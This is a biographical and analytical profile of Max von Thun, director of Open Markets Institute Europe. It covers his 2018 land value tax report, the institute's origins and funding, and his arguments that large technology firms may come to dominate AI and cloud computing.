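# Max von Thun: career and work at the Open Markets Institute

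## Education and career before the Open Markets Institute

Max von Thun directs Open Markets Institute Europe, the Brussels arm of a Washington think tank that campaigns against concentrated economic power. He works on competition policy, especially as it applies to large technology companies.

Competition policy, which Americans call antitrust, covers the laws and enforcement that limit how firms gain and use market power. A firm has market power when it can raise prices, lower quality or dictate terms without losing much business to rivals. This gets easier as market concentration rises, meaning that fewer firms control more of the market. If one company owns nine of a town's ten bakeries, its customers have few alternatives when the bread gets worse. Authorities can fine a dominant firm for abusing its position. They can also act earlier through merger control, which lets a body such as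 the European Commission, the EU's executive, review a takeover and then allow it, attach conditions or block it.

Cases against dominant firms often take years, and one company may come to dominate a digital market long before a ruling. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), EU law since 2022, therefore sets rules in advance. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission designates because other businesses depend on their platforms to reach users. Gatekeepers must, for example, let rival services connect to some of their own. Von Thun wrote in *A Step Forward for the Digital Markets Act, But Big Questions Remain* that the law was a response to the failure of traditional competition law to restrain the largest technology companies. Fines can reach 20 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to *Guarding the Gates*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington research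 institute.

Von Thun came to this field by way of British economic policy, and his best-documented early work is about property tax.

### Degrees and first posts

According to his Open Markets Institute staff biography, Max von Thun studied international relations and philosophy for his BA at the University of Southern California. At University College London he took an MSc in international public policy, and at King's College London a postgraduate diploma in EU competition law. The biography does not list the years.

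Von Thun first held policy roles at the United Nations and at the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a London charity with a research arm, according to an author note in *Replacing business rates* (2018), a report he co-wrote with Corlett, Dixon and others. The note does not give his job titles or make clear which organisation he worked for first.

Next he became lead researcher at the Centre for Entrepreneurs, a British think tank. The note credits him with reports there on the social and economic value of entrepreneurship but does not name them. The centre lists research on business training in prisons, the revival of seaside towns, stereotypes about women who start companies, and refugee entrepreneurs, but the list does not include authors' names, so it is unclear which of these studies, if any, are von Thun's.

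By September 2018 he was a freelance writer and an economic adviser to the Liberal Democrats, a centrist party then in opposition. The staff biography's line about advising "UK parliamentarians on economic policy" most likely refers to this post, though it mentions neither the party nor any member of parliament.

### The 2018 land tax report

Von Thun wrote *Replacing business rates* with three co-authors. Adam Corlett was a tax analyst who had worked in think tanks since 2012. Dominic Humphrey, a former architect, ran a property data firm. Andrew Dixon, an investor in young companies, had founded the party's network for business people and led the research, according to *The party plans to abolish business rates*, an article on Lib Dem Voice, a site for party supporters. The report does not separate von Thun's contribution from the others', so its arguments belong to all four.

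Their target was business rates, an annual tax on the occupiers of shops, offices and factories. The bill is a percentage of the property's estimated market rent, and in 2018–19 the rate for larger premises was 49.3 percent. The tax brought in about £30 billion a year. The estimated rent covers the land and most of what stands on it, including lifts, heating and blast furnaces, but not desks or computers. If a firm improves its building, the estimated rent rises and so does the tax.

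Suppose a retailer spends £60,000 on solar panels, and the panels add £3,000 to the estimated annual rent. The retailer then owes an extra £1,479 every year, about 2.5 percent of the outlay, whether or not the business makes a profit. When Tata Steel spent £185 million rebuilding a blast furnace at Port Talbot in 2013, the site's annual tax bill rose by £400,000. For each pound invested, the solar panels attract more than ten times as much tax as the furnace. The extra tax means that some projects that would just have paid for themselves no longer do, and firms drop them.

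Land is different because nobody produces it, so a tax on a plot's value cannot shrink the supply of plots, and the owner cannot lower the bill by building less. Stuart Adam of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research body, took the same view in evidence to a parliamentary committee, describing the land part of business rates as "about as efficient as a tax can be" and the buildings part as particularly inefficient (Adam, 2019, *Submission to Treasury Committee inquiry*). The four authors thanked him, among several dozen people, for discussions or comments, but his institute had favoured a land tax since at least 2011.

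Corlett and colleagues proposed replacing business rates with a Commercial Landowner Levy. In England the rate would be 59p per £1 of the land's annual rental value, which is the rent the site alone would fetch given the uses that planning rules allow. The rate is higher than 49.3 percent because the levy excludes buildings, leaving less value to tax. They estimated that land makes up about 75 percent of commercial property value in England, and that a levy of 63p would have raised as much as business rates did. They chose 59p so that the change would begin as a tax cut.

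Most of the other figures depend on that 75 percent, which did not come from an official source. The estimate is based on a comparison of rents per square metre for the same type of premises across some 9,700 small postcode areas in England and Wales. It assumes that the cheapest 5 percent of each type stand on land worth nothing, so their whole rent pays for the building. Any rent above that level counts as the value of the location. If the cheapest shops in the country rent for £50 per square metre and shops in one district typically rent for £200, the building accounts for a quarter of the district's rents and the land for three quarters.

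The Office for National Statistics estimates land value by subtracting the cost of a new building from the property's price. Its figures imply a land share of only 41 percent, though they cover the whole United Kingdom and a wider range of structures. The four authors replied that an old building is worth far less than a new replacement, so the official method understates land value. The reply is reasonable, but much depends on it, because a 41 percent share would, in simple proportion, raise the break-even levy from 63p to about £1.15 per £1 of land rent.

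#### Two equal plots

Two neighbouring plots might have the same permitted use, each with land worth £60,000 a year in rent. One has a shop that adds £20,000. The other has a building so derelict that it has dropped off the tax register.

| Plot | Business rates (49.3% of land and building rent) | Levy (59% of land rent) |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | £39,440 | £35,400 |
| Shop, after an extension worth £10,000 a year in rent | £44,370 | £35,400 |
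| Derelict building | £0 | £35,400 |

Owners pay business rates on a shop's extension but nothing on a derelict plot. Some stripped out ceilings and wiring, or demolished whole buildings, to get that exemption. Under the levy, the bill stays the same whether owners improve or damage their buildings.

Adam doubted that a land tax alone would do much to get the derelict plot developed, in comments to *The Economist* that the Liberal Democrat writer Mark Pack reproduced in *Replace broken business rates with a land value tax*. An owner short of cash might have to sell, but a wealthy developer owes the same levy whether the plot is empty or full, so the levy gives no new reason to build. This seems right about the levy alone, but the swap would also scrap business rates, which encourages development because putting up the shop would no longer add £39,440 to the owner's annual tax bill.

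#### Who would pay less

The average business tax bill would fall in 299 of England's 326 local authorities, or 92 percent, the figure the party went on to repeat. The largest regional cut, 27 percent, would go to the East Midlands, where land is cheap and factories are common. London's bills would rise by 11 percent overall and Westminster's by 17 percent.

The 92 percent is a share of authorities. Total bills would fall by only 6 percent, compared with about 17 percent in the typical authority, because so much of the tax comes from a few expensive places. The model also left out reliefs, including the one that exempts many small businesses from rates, so a fall in an area's average bill does not mean that every business there would pay less.

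The levy would also move the bill from tenants to owners. A shopping centre with 30 shops would get one bill instead of 30, and about 590,000 small and medium-sized businesses that rent their premises would stop paying property tax directly. Readers of Lib Dem Voice objected that landlords would put up the rent. City AM's *A land levy would be far fairer than our punitive business rates*, which supports the levy, conceded that landlords would probably pass on much of the cost this way.

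Corlett and colleagues had already accepted this point. They argued that a company whose tax bill falls by £20,000 and whose rent rises by £20,000 is no worse off, and has less paperwork. Adam explains that a business decides what premises are worth to it in total, rent and tax together, so changing who pays the council leaves that total about the same. In the long run the landowner bears a tax on land either way, because the owner can neither move the land nor make less of it.

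The answer works less well for a small firm that already pays no rates, since it would have no savings on rates to offset a higher rent. The authors argued that landlords already capture much of the small-business relief by charging higher rents. They also proposed doubling the Employment Allowance, a discount on employers' payroll tax, from £3,000 to £6,000. But the existing allowance covered the tax on more than three full-time staff on the adult minimum wage, so a shop with two such employees would have gained nothing.

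#### Cable's support and the party's later use of the levy

Vince Cable, then the party's leader and a former business secretary, wrote a foreword to the report. He pointed out that a land tax on business property was already Liberal Democrat policy, and credited the report with "the empirical evidence and practical detail that have until now been missing". The four authors added a rate, a map of winners and losers, and a name for the policy. Cable almost certainly wrote the City AM article too, since its writer mentions chairing the parliamentary group on land values, which Cable chaired.

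The party kept using the name for years. Rugby Liberal Democrats' *Liberal Democrats will scrap business rates* (2019) repeated the 92 percent figure during that year's general election campaign. The levy was again among the party's manifesto promises in 2024, according to the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *General Election 2024* (2024). It has not become law. Asked about the idea in a parliamentary question in December 2025, the Treasury minister pointed to the government's own changes to business rates, according to Parallel Parliament's *Leisure and Retail Trade* (2025).

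### The turn to competition policy

The 2018 report hardly mentions market power. It describes multinationals' profit shifting as unfair to smaller firms, but treats corporation tax as the remedy. It attributes part of high-street chains' trouble to changing tastes and technology, which it calls "competition in action".

Von Thun also worked as a consultant on EU and UK technology and competition policy, according to CPDP's *Max von Thun*, a speaker profile for a Brussels conference on privacy and data protection. Informa Connect's *Max von Thun*, a profile for a competition law conference in November 2026, adds that he advised businesses. He probably did this work between his Liberal Democrat post and his time at the Open Markets Institute, since the 2018 author note does not mention it. Neither profile names the consultancy or its clients.

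The consulting and the King's College diploma are the two known steps in von Thun's move from tax to competition policy. Without a date for the diploma, we can't tell whether his studies led to the work or resulted from it. He does not seem to have explained in any published interview or essay why he changed fields.

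## Joining Open Markets and building its European office

The Open Markets Institute (OMI) began as a research programme at New America, another Washington think tank. Barry Lynn, a former correspondent for the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse, led the programme and now runs the institute. New America expelled Lynn's team in 2017, soon after he praised a European Commission fine against Google.

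### The split from New America

The Commission fined Google $2.7 billion in June 2017 for breaking EU competition law. Lynn published a statement welcoming the EU's action and calling for more like it (Morris, 2017, *Fired Google Critic Says Monopoly Power Puts 'All Society at Risk'*). The statement was awkward for New America because Google had given it more than $21 million (Axios, 2017, *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank*), and Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, was also a donor.

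Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president, soon emailed Lynn that "the time has come for Open Markets and New America to part ways". The whole team of nearly ten full-time employees and unpaid fellows would have to leave, according to the Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, a summary of the New York Times report that broke the story.

In the same email, Slaughter wrote that the decision was "in no way based on the content" of Lynn's work, but also accused him of "imperiling the institution as a whole" (Hackett, 2017, *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader*). Sarah Miller, who left with Lynn, told Axios that Slaughter had passed on a message from Schmidt to Lynn. Slaughter publicly denied that Google had lobbied for the expulsion, calling the claim "absolutely false". She blamed Lynn's "repeated refusal to adhere to New America's standards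 of openness and institutional collegiality". A Google spokesperson said the company respected the independence and staffing decisions of the groups it supported and would keep funding New America.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Slaughter's denial was about lobbying for the expulsion, and a think tank's president can worry about losing a donor's money even if the donor asks for nothing. "Imperiling the institution" sounds like more than a complaint about manners. But Miller was describing what Lynn had heard from Slaughter about Schmidt. That is weak evidence, and Google's part in the decision remains unproven.

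Lynn's team launched a website, Citizens Against Monopoly, promising to "make sure Google doesn't get away with this", and began setting up an independent non-profit.

### Lynn's case against monopoly

Lynn argues that monopoly threatens democracy and personal liberty as well as people's finances. Pincock and Winsor reported in OMI's newsletter, *The Corner Newsletter*, that he told a University of Chicago conference in April 2026 that a few corporations were carrying out a "direct takeover" of state power in the United States.

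He is arguing against the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers, including Milton Friedman and Robert Bork, who put economic efficiency first. Its followers judge mergers and business practices by consumer welfare, and think authorities should intervene only if customers would face higher prices, less output or worse quality. OMI holds that some 40 years of this thinking closed markets to newcomers and concentrated political power, according to the grant description in the Hewlett Foundation's *Open Markets* (2019). Critics make a similar complaint about the European Commission in The Brussels Times' podcast episode *How the EU Learned to Love the Chicago School* (2026).

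Suppose two of a country's three newspaper groups merge, share their printing presses and cut subscription prices by 10 percent. An authority concerned only with consumer welfare would probably approve the deal, as long as the papers got no worse. On Lynn's view, the authority should probably block it, because one owner would choose the front-page news for most of the country's newspaper readers, and few politicians would want to oppose that owner.

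Pincock and Winsor see the same danger in Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster. Live Nation gave $500,000 to Donald Trump's inauguration, hired lobbyists close to the president and put a Trump ally on its board. One week into its monopoly trial in 2026, the federal government settled. Thirty-three states and the District of Columbia rejected the settlement, continued the trial and won on every count. Pincock and Winsor treat the settlement as something the company nearly bought, which is plausible, but the sequence of events doesn't prove it. The case doesn't help anyone choose between Lynn's standard and the Chicago School's, because the jury also found that Live Nation had driven up ticket prices, which both standards would condemn.

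The harder problem for Lynn is the discretion that the wider mandate gives an authority. Economists can estimate a price rise, but nobody has an agreed measure of harm to democracy, so the authority has more room to punish a government's enemies or spare its friends. Sandeep Vaheesan, OMI's legal director, favours "bright-line rules", which leave less to an official's judgement. A ban on all mergers above a certain market share, for example, would address much of the objection, but it would also block some harmless deals.

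There is also a tactical disagreement. In *Improving transatlantic cooperation on digital competition*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Meyers (2025) argues that enforcers withstand political pressure better when they tie their cases to consumer welfare, competitiveness and growth. Lynn is betting that people will defend competition policy more readily if they see it as a defence of their freedom.

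Von Thun's 2018 land tax report hardly touched on market power, but he has since taken up Lynn's language. By 2026 he was speaking of "our movement to defend open markets and democratic accountability" in an Open Markets Institute press release.

### Who pays for the institute

Foundations and individuals fund OMI, which refuses corporate sponsorship. Its donor list, last updated in August 2021, sorts gifts above $10,000 into bands (Open Markets Institute, 2021). The Knight Foundation, a large funder of journalism, was the only named donor to have given $500,000 or more. Two other entries at that level were anonymous. Based on the minimum for each band, the listed donors had given at least $3.68 million, including at least $1.61 million from anonymous donors.

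This is uncomfortable for an institute whose founders blamed a donor for their expulsion. The ban on corporate money would have kept out Google's gifts to New America, but not Schmidt's personal ones.

The Hewlett Foundation awarded OMI $300,000 over two years in October 2024, according to the foundation's *Open Markets* (2024). An arm of the Open Society Foundations, the philanthropic network that George Soros founded, gave OMI $180,000 in 2017 and $200,000 in 2019 for work on internet platforms, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups.

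Websites that compile data on non-profits give more recent totals. Impala's *OPEN MARKETS INSTITUTE* puts the 2024 budget at about $3.9 million and lists grants that year from Knight, the Ford Foundation and Fidelity Charitable, which passes on money for individual donors. The largest grant was more than $1.9 million. Grantable puts 2024 revenue at $2.9 million. If both figures are right, the budget exceeded the year's income by about $1 million, and OMI relied heavily on one funder.

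None of these figures show what the Brussels office costs or who pays for it. According to the Open Markets Institute, OMI Europe did take part in a 2025 charity fundraiser organised by the Proton Foundation. The foundation is the main shareholder of Proton, a Swiss email company that competes with Google. OMI's rule allows money from foundations, but Proton stands to gain when regulators restrain Google.

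### Von Thun's arrival and first title

OMI opened its Brussels office in January 2023, according to a job advertisement it placed about three years later. The advertisement mentions a Europe director but does not name von Thun, and OMI does not seem to have publicly announced his appointment.

Von Thun was in the job by June 2024. He wrote *Competition, Not Consolidation, Is the Key to a Resilient and Innovative Europe* under an OMI job title in the run-up to that month's European elections. He may well have started much earlier, perhaps when the office opened, but the article doesn't show when.

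His first title was Director of Europe and Transatlantic Partnerships. His job was to lead OMI's research and advocacy in Europe and to work towards "greater alignment in transatlantic competition policy and enforcement", in the words of his speaker profile at CPDP, the Brussels privacy conference.

Alignment between the EU and the United States matters because the largest technology companies answer to separate authorities in each. If the European Commission makes a company open its app store to rivals and American authorities do not, the company can keep its old terms in the United States. It can also ask the American government to defend it against the Commission. Both are harder when American and European authorities agree.

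This looked achievable in 2023. Lina Khan, OMI's former legal director, had since 2021 chaired the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two main US competition authorities. Sarah Miller, the colleague who had spoken to Axios about the 2017 split, became Khan's special adviser in 2023, according to InfluenceWatch.

Lynn (2024), in *Letter to the Financial Times Editor from Open Markets Institute's Barry Lynn*, thanked the European Commission for its "admirable and important work" in years when American governments practised "extreme laissez faire". But he described a "true revolution" in American thinking and enforcement since 2016. This suggests that OMI's idea of alignment was partly that Europe should learn from Khan's generation of enforcers.

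The task became harder after Trump returned to office in 2025. US officials openly oppose the Digital Markets Act, though Meyers argues that American and European priorities on digital competition remain similar. OMI has kept bringing the two sides together. A newsletter from Lynn about a two-day conference lists speakers including Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for democracy and justice; Mario Monti, the former Italian prime minister; Senator Cory Booker; Representative Jamie Raskin; and Jonathan Kanter, the Justice Department's former head of antitrust. The three Americans could not speak for the Trump administration or direct its enforcers, since Booker and Raskin are Democrats and Kanter had left office.

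Von Thun's present title, Director of Open Markets Institute Europe, no longer mentions transatlantic partnerships. His staff biography at the Open Markets Institute also leaves out the task of alignment and says he works on policies for "an open, resilient, and democratic European economy". OMI has not explained the change. It could plausibly be a response to events in Washington, or the office may have grown to the point where the old title no longer fit.

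### The 2026 expansion

OMI announced a "major expansion" in Europe in April 2026, with von Thun in charge. The press release has no date, but *The Corner* carried the news in the week after the Ticketmaster jury verdict, which Paul, Weiss' *Live Nation/Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict* (2026) dates to 15 April. OMI had already used the name "Open Markets Institute Europe" that winter, when it advertised for a policy and advocacy lead.

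The advertisement offered €70,000 to €90,000 a year for someone who would work "closely alongside the Europe Director". The recruit would help settle OMI's positions, build alliances, organise events and write short papers for policymakers. The job required direct experience of advocacy.

Giorgos Verdi got the job. He had led research on technology and geopolitics at the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and had advised small firms on EU digital policy, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Our People » Giorgos Verdi*. He had also run a campaign for a member of the European Parliament. Von Thun's background is mostly in research and advice, so Verdi brought experience the office probably needed.

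George Colville was already there on a placement through the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy. He became a policy analyst in the expansion. Colville studied law and history at Cambridge and then the social science of the internet at Oxford, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Our People » George Colville*. In his Oxford thesis, he examined whether the market for foundation models, the large AI models that companies build other products on, tends towards natural monopoly. In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. The question matters to OMI because breaking up such a firm could raise costs, and a government might do better to regulate it like a water company.

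Including Claire Lavin, a research fellow, the European team has four of the 21 people on the Open Markets Institute's staff list. Lynn, the executive director, and Courtney Radsch continue to support its work from elsewhere in the organisation. Radsch joined in June 2023 to direct OMI's Center for Journalism and Liberty, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Announces Dr. Courtney C. Radsch as Director* (2023). She studies news markets and how the press can stay independent of large platforms, and previously led advocacy at the Committee to Protect Journalists. Audrey Stienon, who manages OMI's industrial policy programme, has written with von Thun on AI.

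#### The Advisory Council

The press release also introduced a European Advisory Council with ten members.

| Member | Position at the launch |
|---|---|
| Alberto Alemanno | Professor of EU law and policy, HEC Paris |
| Robin Berjon | Principal, Supramundane Agency |
| Cori Crider | Executive director, Future of Tech Institute |
| Kati Cseres | Associate professor of law, University of Amsterdam |
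| Liza Lovdahl Gormsen | Director, Competition Law Forum, British Institute of International and Comparative Law |
| Georg Riekeles | Associate director, European Policy Centre |
| Alan Riley | Senior fellow, Atlantic Council |
| Marietje Schaake | Technology policy expert and former member of the European Parliament |
| José Ignacio Torreblanca | Professor, UNED University, and fellow, European Council on Foreign Relations |
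| Tommaso Valletti | Professor of economics, Imperial College Business School |

The council's stated purpose is to bring together experts, technologists and former policymakers "to defend fair markets and democratic accountability". The Open Markets Institute did not say how often the council would meet or whether von Thun would have to follow its advice.

Some members have worked in the institutions that von Thun is trying to influence. Valletti was the Commission's chief competition economist, a post that involves judging the economic evidence in merger and antitrust cases. Schaake sat in the European Parliament, which amends and votes on laws such as the Digital Markets Act. She said at the launch that AI was speeding up the concentration of power in "unaccountable big tech companies".

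The council is unlikely to oppose von Thun much. Crider is also a senior fellow at OMI, Valletti and Lovdahl Gormsen sit on its Academic Advisory Board, and Schaake has co-written an article with von Thun. The press release lists no member from a large technology company and no prominent defender of the consumer welfare standard.

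## Reports and articles on AI and market power

Throughout his writing on AI, von Thun argues that the companies that already dominate search, cloud computing and office software can use that power to dominate AI as well, and that governments should stop them while the market is still young.

### The main publications, 2023–2026

The Open Markets Institute (OMI) published the first of these, *AI in the Public Interest*, on 15 November 2023. *AI in the Public Interest* connected two debates that had mostly run separately, one about generative AI and the other about monopoly online. OMI's announcement lists no authors, so von Thun's share of the work is unclear, but his later writing builds on the paper.

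On 31 July 2024, Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion pieces to newspapers, published *Monopolies Are to Blame for Generative AI's Hallucinations* under Max von Thun's own name. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. Google had just added AI-written summaries to its search results, and one suggested using glue to help cheese stick to pizza. In the article, which the Taipei Times (2024) reprinted, von Thun argued that Google could release something so unreliable because a company with about 90 percent of web search has little fear of losing customers.

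Von Thun and Daniel Hanley, a legal analyst at OMI, gave the fullest version of the argument in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (October 2024). The title page credits the support of the non-profit Mozilla Foundation, but OMI lists the Mozilla Corporation, the foundation's commercial subsidiary and the maker of the Firefox browser, as joint publisher. The difference matters because OMI refuses corporate sponsorship, and OMI's page does not explain it. Von Thun and Hanley also wrote a shorter piece for the magazine CounterPunch, *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, in which they conceded that there was "a lot of unwarranted hype" about the technology.

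*AI and Market Concentration*, by von Thun, Radsch and Michelle Nie, then OMI's EU tech policy fellow, came out some time after the October report. It turned the argument into a list of policies for the United States, the EU and Britain. Von Thun used the launch to reject a "wait and see" approach.

He then turned to cloud computing, the renting of computing power and storage over the internet. On 9 February 2026 OMI published *Taming the Hyperscalers*, a policy brief by von Thun and Colville. Hyperscalers are the few largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An earlier OMI plan, *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, proposed regulating the cloud as a utility, and the brief applies that plan to Europe.

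In *Fighting for Democracy Amid the AI Race* (2026), an article for a competition law periodical, von Thun and Stienon turned to industrial policy, or government support for chosen industries. The article came out on 30 March, and OMI posted it on 7 April. They warned that governments trying to "win" an AI race may strengthen corporate control of the technology. For example, if a government pays for a data centre but lets Microsoft run it on Microsoft's terms, the public money makes Microsoft harder to challenge.

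### From chips to political power

Von Thun and Hanley begin their argument with the thousands of specialised chips needed to train a large AI model. They write that Nvidia's share of designing the most advanced chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of manufacturing them are each roughly 80 to 95 percent. Most developers rent the chips from cloud companies, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about two-thirds of the cloud market in 2024.

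Developers also need data, skilled staff and enough money to survive years of losses, and large technology companies have more of all three. Meta, for instance, could lose over $40 billion on virtual reality because its other businesses paid for it. People's conversations with a popular chatbot help its owner improve the next version, which attracts more people and so provides more data. Von Thun and Hanley expected this loop to make it "exceptionally difficult" for newcomers to catch up.

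The product also has to reach customers. Microsoft can put its assistant into Office, and Google can put its own into search and Android phones, while a start-up with an equally good assistant has to persuade people to look for it.

Von Thun and Hanley also regard deals between large technology companies and AI start-ups as close to mergers. A start-up that cannot pay for computing power may accept money from a cloud company, then spend much of it on that company's servers. By 2024 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while Google and Amazon had together put $6 billion into Anthropic. OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud exclusively at the time, but Anthropic's deal with Amazon seemed to have no such condition. Microsoft also hired the chief executive and much of the staff of another start-up, Inflection, without buying the company. Von Thun and Hanley predicted that partners would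 hold back from competing with each other, since OpenAI would want to protect its funding and Microsoft its investment.

According to this argument, the winners could use their position to raise prices or let quality fall. They could also influence public debate, because people who get their news through an AI model see what its owner has chosen to show them. Governments could come to depend on them too. In the Financial Times article *Cloud computing is too important to be left to the Big Three*, von Thun pointed out that people now rely on the cloud to pay taxes and look up medical results. A government that depends on its suppliers in this way may hesitate to confront them. The claim about political influence is central to OMI's thinking, but von Thun's AI publications offer less measurable evidence for it than for the rest of the argument.

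### Remedies

OMI said in 2023 that regulators should use existing laws first and create new ones only where strictly necessary. Several of its proposals would allow authorities to use existing laws to stop deals or even break up companies.

| Problem | Proposed remedy | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers depend on a few cloud companies | Regulate the cloud as a public utility, with fair terms for every customer | 2023 report; brief with Radsch and Nie |
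| Cloud companies compete with their own customers | Separate the cloud businesses from Amazon, Google and Microsoft | 2023 report; brief with Colville |
| Partnerships tie start-ups to large companies | Block new deals and undo exclusive ones | 2023 report; report with Hanley |
| Rivals cannot get comparable data | Treat data that large platforms collect through essential services as public, and regulate access | 2023 report |
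| Customers struggle to change provider | Require portable data and services that work together | Report with Hanley |

Separation is the most drastic of these. Google would have to sell its cloud business under full ownership separation, or run it at arm's length under functional separation. Either would help a start-up that rents servers from Google while competing with Google's AI model, because the cloud business would have less reason to favour that model.

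Separating the three cloud divisions from their parent companies would not alone make the cloud market less concentrated, because their combined share would stay the same. Von Thun and Colville therefore also want rules that help smaller providers win customers, a duty on cloud companies to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access, and a central EU body to oversee the dominant providers.

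#### Europe's cloud market as an example

In *Testimony before the European Parliament's Internal Market Committee*, von Thun said three American companies held around 70 percent of Europe's cloud infrastructure. European providers had 15 percent, half their share in 2017.

European providers still grew, but much more slowly than the market. If the market was worth 100 in 2017 and has since quadrupled to 400, their sales would have doubled from 30 to 60 even as their share fell from 30 to 15 percent. The three American companies would now be selling 280.

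Von Thun blames structural barriers and anti-competitive practices such as bundling, in which a company sells products together so that customers have little reason to buy one elsewhere. The market shares are not enough to confirm this, because they would be the same if customers had preferred the American services. The cost of switching is a better test. Suppose a hospital group pays €1 million a year for cloud services and a European rival offers the same for €900,000. If switching costs €250,000 in fees and rewritten software, the group would need two and a half years to recover the money, or six months if new rules cut the cost to €50,000.

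This is why von Thun and Colville emphasized the Digital Markets Act and the Data Act, an EU law with rules on switching cloud providers. They asked the Commission to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses as gatekeepers more quickly. According to the Open Markets Institute, the Commission had designated both by September 2026. But Colville argued in a new brief that this would change little unless the EU updated the gatekeepers' obligations to suit the cloud.

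*Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act* records a similar complaint by OMI about the Commission's proposed act. In support, von Thun compared the cloud to electricity: "Europe wouldn't outsource its power grid to three foreign corporations". The comparison illustrates the risk of dependence but is less useful for deciding how to regulate the cloud. A power grid is a natural monopoly, whereas several cloud companies can serve the same town. That makes the cloud easier to open to competition and weakens the case for treating it permanently as a utility.

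### Two reports on AI agents

OMI extended the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking travel for their users, in separate reports in June and November 2026. Pincock and Winsor previewed OMI's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) in the newsletter of 17 November. Colville probably wrote or co-wrote it, since Colville (2026) said three days later, in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, that "we" had written it. There is no clear sign that von Thun wrote any of that report.

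Colville fears that one agent could replace the dozens of apps and websites a person now uses. Its owner could then charge shops a commission to reach customers, favour advertisers, or use personal data to work out the highest price each buyer would accept. He counts 29 Google products that could feed or promote Google's assistant, and 18 for Microsoft's.

Sally Hubbard, a senior fellow, wrote the June report, *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* She had already warned that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were building agents into their dominant products. Her report starts from the law of agency, under which an estate agent or lawyer has a duty to serve the client, and she wants the same duty to apply to AI agents that do those jobs. That duty could help even in a market with a single provider, though Colville is more concerned with preventing such a market from forming.

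### Testing the argument

The best evidence against von Thun's argument concerns AI models themselves. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. It also finds that eight developers had a model offering the best performance at its price in 2026, compared with two about three years earlier, and that a model typically kept that lead for only a few months. Some of the eight are large technology companies and others are specialised newcomers from the United States and China.

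Early leaders have not pulled away so far, as they should have if user data had created the loop that von Thun and Hanley described. The prediction about partners also looks weaker now. Colville himself lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the companies that have released personal agents since mid-2026, so two start-ups are competing directly with their large investors. The investments may still make them compete less fiercely, but have not stopped them from launching rival products.

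Prices have fallen too. The OECD's quality-adjusted index dropped by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, so work that cost €50 at the start of the period would cost about €10 at the end.

In the 2024 article, von Thun borrowed the writer Cory Doctorow's account of how technology companies start with cheap, useful services, then raise their prices or make them worse once customers have nowhere else to go. Today's falling AI prices would fit the first stage. This is a fair warning about subsidised services, but it doesn't explain all of the fall. A company that raised the price of an older level of performance would lose customers to the many others now offering it, including developers of open models that anyone can run. The argument also makes the theory hard to test, because both cheap and expensive AI would fit it, the first as preparation for monopoly and the second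 as its result.

The price figures also don't measure the total cost of using AI. The OECD warns that this cost may rise even as unit prices fall, because AI agents process far more text per task than chatbots do.

The OECD's findings support von Thun further up the supply chain, in cloud computing and chips. It estimates that the three largest cloud companies held 74 percent of the world market in 2023, and that Nvidia held 90 percent of the market for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Few newcomers could match that spending. Start-ups that compete to build better models may all rent computing power from the same three cloud companies, and the OECD expects the risks from such bottlenecks to grow. It also shares von Thun's concern about companies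 that combine their AI with products people already use.

The OECD recommends milder remedies than von Thun. It wants authorities to monitor the market, help services work together, and examine takeovers and partnerships, but does not call for breaking up the cloud companies. It accepts that concentration could become permanent if authorities act late, but warns that acting early could hamper innovation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long to wait. The evidence seems to support von Thun's urgency more for cloud computing, where a few companies have kept high market shares, than for AI models, where the leaders change every few months.

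#### Monopoly and hallucinations

The 2024 article's headline claim, that monopolies are to blame for hallucinations, was too strong. Von Thun reported that many experts regard hallucinations as intrinsic to the technology. If they are right, the products of companies in a competitive market would have them too. He also cited OpenAI's ChatGPT as an example of a monopolist's unreliable product, although his report with Hanley treats OpenAI as a start-up that depends on Microsoft.

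In the same article he called competition between technology giants "almost always a mirage". That description fits web search better than AI models. He noted that Google's and Microsoft's market shares in search barely move, whereas the OECD found leadership in AI models highly contested. The claim about hallucinations holds only in a narrower form, which is that a dominant company can put a faulty product in front of billions of people and lose few of them.

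### AI safety

Von Thun does not seem to have published anything on catastrophic risk from AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems. When he writes about safety, he mostly means reliable products, privacy and the resilience of infrastructure. In his newsletter post *Welcome to the Nexus*, von Thun (2026) listed restrictions on access to American AI models among the threats to Europe, but his concern was dependence on foreign suppliers.

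Von Thun recognises that competition alone will not make AI safe. In the 2024 article, he wrote that technology companies were rushing out untested products in an "AI arms race" to impress investors, and that slightly more competition between them would not be enough. He called binding rules such as the EU's AI Act "a necessary first step". According to the Open Markets Institute, he praises the law's intent but regrets that it does not tackle the dominance of the largest companies.

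If companies cut corners because they are racing, adding more companies could make the race worse and give regulators more developers to supervise. Von Thun's remedies do not resolve this problem, and breaking up the cloud industry would not help much with it.

Companies that agree to slow AI development together could break competition law, so some people want to exempt safety agreements. Von Thun's colleagues Hanley and Arnav Rao, OMI's AI policy lead, oppose an exemption and instead propose a standards body under government supervision, according to the Open Markets Institute. Anita Jane, OMI's editorial director, has argued that AI's real danger is concentrated corporate power, not superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Von Thun does not seem to have taken a public position on either question.

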